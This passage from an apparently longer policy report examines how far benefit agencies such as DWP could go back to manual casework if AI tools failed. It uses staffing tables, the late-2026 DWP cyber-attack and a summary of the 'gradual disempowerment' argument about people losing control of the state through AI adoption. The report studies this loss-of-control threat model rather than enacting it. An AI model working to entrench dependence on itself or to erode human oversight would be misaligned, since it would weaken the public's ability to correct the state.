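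These figures greatly overstate what DWP would need today, because it added the scanner to its existing processes and clerks still open the letters. If the scanner stopped, DWP would lose only its early warning about people in crisis. Without the second tool, which helps send each letter to the right office, staff would have to do all of that work themselves, which would take about 28 people at 30 seconds a letter.

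The realistic number is therefore nearer 28 than 170, as long as the clerks still read whole letters. If DWP came to rely on the scanner and told clerks to act only on its labels, the number would rise towards 170, even with the same tool. DWP could also reduce the loss with a simple search for words such as "evicted", like the one it uses on Universal Credit messages. The search would miss more than a good reader would, but it needs few staff and no language model.

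### Claims that need experienced staff

Most literate adults can learn to recognise a plea for help in a letter, but learning to decide disability claims takes much longer. The invented office described earlier receives 10,000 claims a week, each taking two hours by hand. In the table, the tool stops working and recruits decide no claims in their first year, which is close to what auditors found for American disability examiners.

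| Staff able to decide claims | Claims decided each week | Claims waiting after a year |
|---|---|---|
| **570** | 10,000 | 0 |
| **456** | 8,000 | 104,000 |
| **285** | 5,000 | 260,000 |
| **57** | 1,000 | 468,000 |

With the 456 staff left after the 20% cut described in the last section, the office would be about ten weeks behind by the end of the year, though overtime could make up part of the shortfall. With only the 57 reviewers from the sampling model, it would be 47 weeks behind. Each reviewer would also have nine recruits to train, so even the estimate of 1,000 decisions a week is optimistic.

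The main obstacle to going back to working by hand is delay, which would do much more damage than the expense. A claimant who waits a year for a disability payment may lose her home before it arrives. Employing the other 513 people would cost about £26 million a year, or £49 for each claim received.

An agency with 57 reviewers would look for an alternative to working by hand. It could extend existing awards, or pay the claims most likely to succeed and check them later, which would cost money but protect claimants. It could also decide that the tool was sound enough after all. Managers would then be judging the tool's safety knowing they couldn't run the service without it, which is a good reason to have somebody outside the agency judge it instead.

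### The cyber-attack on DWP

ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reported that DWP detected a cyber incident on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026, took many of its online services offline as a precaution, and confirmed two days later that the attack was deliberate. On the Friday morning, DWP (2026) had announced that regular benefit and pension payments would go out as normal.

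Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* lists nine benefits whose online systems were affected, including Universal Credit, the State Pension and PIP. The attack also affected Tell Us Once, the service for reporting a death. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026), citing The Independent, reported that 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants could not reach their online journals.

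Payments were disrupted much less, though some claimants said that their money was late or missing. DWP makes about 2.5 million regular payments a day, worth about £1.3 billion, according to a Guardian report quoted in Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*. *UK DWP cyber-attack*, Semblen's digest of press coverage, records that DWP insiders told The Guardian that Friday's payments would already have gone out earlier in the week, so the first day showed little about whether payments could continue. But Martin (2026) confirmed in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that payments were still going out the following week.

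DWP used its phone lines as the fallback and put 600 extra staff on them on Monday 30 November, according to BBC and Guardian reports in Semblen's timeline. The Guardian described the staff as seconded civil servants, meaning they came from other work. The Universal Credit helpline opens only on weekdays, so its callers went just one working day without the extra help.

At ten minutes a call, 600 people could answer at most about 26,600 calls a day, or one for every 315 people on Universal Credit. That may have been enough, since most claimants had no reason to ring while their payments arrived. Claimants with urgent news had more reason to worry. DWP's program for flagging urgent journal messages normally processes about 2 million messages a month, or roughly 400,000 in six days. If 1% of those are urgent, as in the earlier example, about 4,000 people would have had to phone, go to a jobcentre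 or wait.

DWP reduced the harm by temporarily changing its rules. It said that nobody would be sanctioned for failing to do something the attack had prevented, and claimants could ask to have most new claims backdated. But Citizens Advice warned that DWP could not backdate claims for PIP, Disability Living Allowance or Attendance Allowance, which people could still make by phone. It told callers who couldn't get through to write down when they rang and how long they waited. Someone in Anne Marsh's position who spent three days trying to get through might have lost three days of benefit.

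The Universal Credit site came back online on 2 December, six days after the attack, while pensions and PIP remained offline. Carter (2026), in *Universal Credit Website Back Online*, reported that DWP still could not verify the identities of new claimants online. A day later Peters (2026), in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*, wrote that access might come and go at first. On 3 December the minister Greenwood told Parliament that the department had not estimated what the episode cost.

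None of this shows that DWP depends on language models. The prime minister said that the attackers had used AI tools, but the services that went offline were mainly websites and accounts. Claimants would have lost those even if the department had never bought a model. DWP hasn't said whether the attack interrupted its letter scanner.

The episode does show that DWP can move several hundred people to a simple task within days. That is more than the 170 or 340 needed to read every letter, so a short outage of the scanner should be manageable. The result does not extend to PIP decisions, because a civil servant from another team can learn to take a change of address in a few days, but not to judge how far someone can walk "repeatedly". The secondments also left other work undone, which a department can tolerate more easily for a week than for a year.

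### The gradual disempowerment argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) raise a much larger worry about whether the use of AI could be reversed. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small, sensible decisions to use AI, without any AI system seizing power. Their argument about the state can be put in five steps.

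1. States serve their citizens partly because they need them. Governments rely on people to pay taxes, fight wars and administer the law, and people whose work is needed can bargain, object or refuse.
2. AI can do a growing share of this work, so the state will need less human labour.
3. People will then have less influence. Elections and courts may continue, but they are weaker when few people take part in running the state or understand how it reaches its decisions.
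4. Going back will cost more each year. Skills fade, organisations reshape themselves around the technology, and a state that gives it up falls behind its rivals.
5. The loss of influence could therefore become irreversible in practice, even if most people would like to undo it.

Casework illustrates the third step. Suppose a badly drafted rule stops payments to people in hospital. If a hundred case managers apply it, they will see the results every week, and some will complain to their managers, their union or an MP. If a model applies the rule and staff read one decision in ten, far fewer people will be able to notice and object. A strike by the remaining staff would also have less effect. Some ministers would welcome that, and so might claimants who depend on prompt payment, but it removes one of the ways officials have restrained governments.

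Claimants can use AI to understand a refusal and write an appeal, and auditors can use it to search thousands of files for the same mistake. Either use could give people more influence over an agency than they have now. So citizens' role doesn't have to shrink along with that of officials, though it may if agencies adopt the tools faster than claimants and auditors do.

The second step has hardly begun in the agencies covered here. Britain's civil service was still growing at the end of 2025, DWP was hiring, and officials still signed most of the decisions. The evidence for the fourth step is also thin, but the mechanism is familiar from ordinary administration. Once a reduced service becomes normal, restoring the old one looks like a new expense that somebody has to justify. According to a UK Parliament transcript, MPs heard at the start of a committee session on DWP that the department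 had decided to make permanent some measures that reduced jobcentre support for Universal Credit claimants. AI was not the reason given.

### Old computers, new recruits and replacement models

One objection is that administration became dependent on machines long ago. Nobody could make 2.5 million payments a day with pen and paper. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told a committee that ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, had incapacitated councils' social care systems and left front-line workers without information they needed to protect vulnerable people. Councils need better security and backups to deal with this, and few people would conclude that they should go back to paper.

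This objection is right that dependence isn't a fault in itself, but it applies less well to judgment than to payment systems. A payment system follows written rules, so engineers can rebuild it from those rules and a copy of the data. An agency has no similar record from which to rebuild its case managers' ability to see that "then stops to rest" leaves out something important. If those case managers leave while the tool is running smoothly, the agency may not notice the loss until it needs them.

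Agencies can also rehire, sometimes quickly. The best available test of this objection is the Home Office's recruitment of over 800 asylum decision-makers in 2023. Far fewer of the department's sampled decisions were satisfactory afterwards than in 2019 and 2020. It had also shortened its training and was trying to clear a backlog, so recruitment doesn't explain the whole decline. Still, this suggests that an agency can restore its headcount well before it restores the quality of its work. An agency would do better if it kept in touch with former caseworkers and paid some of them to return for a few weeks each year.

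The third objection is the strongest when a supplier withdraws a model. Several companies sell capable models, and an agency can download others and run them itself. It can therefore replace the withdrawn model, perhaps with a better one, and never return to manual work. The agency would then depend on language models, much as it depends on electricity, but not on any one supplier.

If an agency replaces its model, someone still has to check that the new one works. The new model may leave out different facts, and a scanner's old thresholds may not suit it. Testers would need to compare its summaries with files in which experts have already identified the important facts. An agency that still has those experts could probably test a replacement within weeks. An agency without them would have to trust the supplier's figures or use another model to judge the summaries, and models are poor at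 finding omissions. Replacing the model also wouldn't help if a court objected to all generative summaries, or if all the available models had the same fault.

All three objections therefore hold for an agency that can still check the AI's work. Such an agency might reasonably let its ability to do casework by hand shrink, particularly for work that can wait. An agency that has lost both abilities can't easily go back to the old process or tell whether the new one is sound, so the fourth step of the disempowerment argument would describe it fairly well.

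### Signs that dependence is becoming irreversible

An agency could watch for this with information that it mostly has already or could collect cheaply.

| Sign | How to measure it | What agencies publish |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff could decide far fewer claims unaided than arrive** | Timed drills without the tool | No known figures |
| **Few staff have ever decided claims without it** | Personnel records | Some turnover figures, but not this share |
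| **Nobody can judge a replacement model** | Experts mark its answers on closed cases | No known results |
| **The agency takes on work that it can do only with the tool** | Workload and staffing plans | Little; a campaign group published France Travail's plan |
| **A serious known fault doesn't lead the agency to stop** | Dates of discovery, pause and repair | Occasional audits |

France Travail's plan for 400,000 more checks with the same number of inspectors is an example of the fourth sign. But the size of the workload does not show how much harm a failure would cause. If the inspection tool failed, the service could carry out fewer checks and few jobseekers would suffer, whereas people would go without money if a tool that approves disability payments failed.

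The last sign is the most direct because it concerns what an agency does when it has a reason to stop using a tool. VA's software for death benefits may be an early example, since it was still making similar errors a year after the period auditors first reviewed. Slow repairs could explain this just as well as dependence on the software. Auditors could find out which explanation is right by asking how many of those claims VA staff could have decided themselves, and how soon.

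No agency covered here is known to publish how many cases its staff could handle without AI. Veterans Affairs Canada unintentionally came closest when its staff worked overtime to clear thousands of claims before most employees had the summary tool. Repeating that effort in 2028 would be informative because many of the same staff may have worked from summaries for two years by then.

DWP could replace the three-minute assumption with a measured figure by having seven people read 1,000 of one day's letters. The scanner would run as usual, and the readers wouldn't know which letters it had flagged. At three minutes a letter, they would finish in a day. If they needed two days, the estimate of 170 staff would double to 340. Any urgent letters they found that the scanner had missed could go straight to the team that helps vulnerable claimants.
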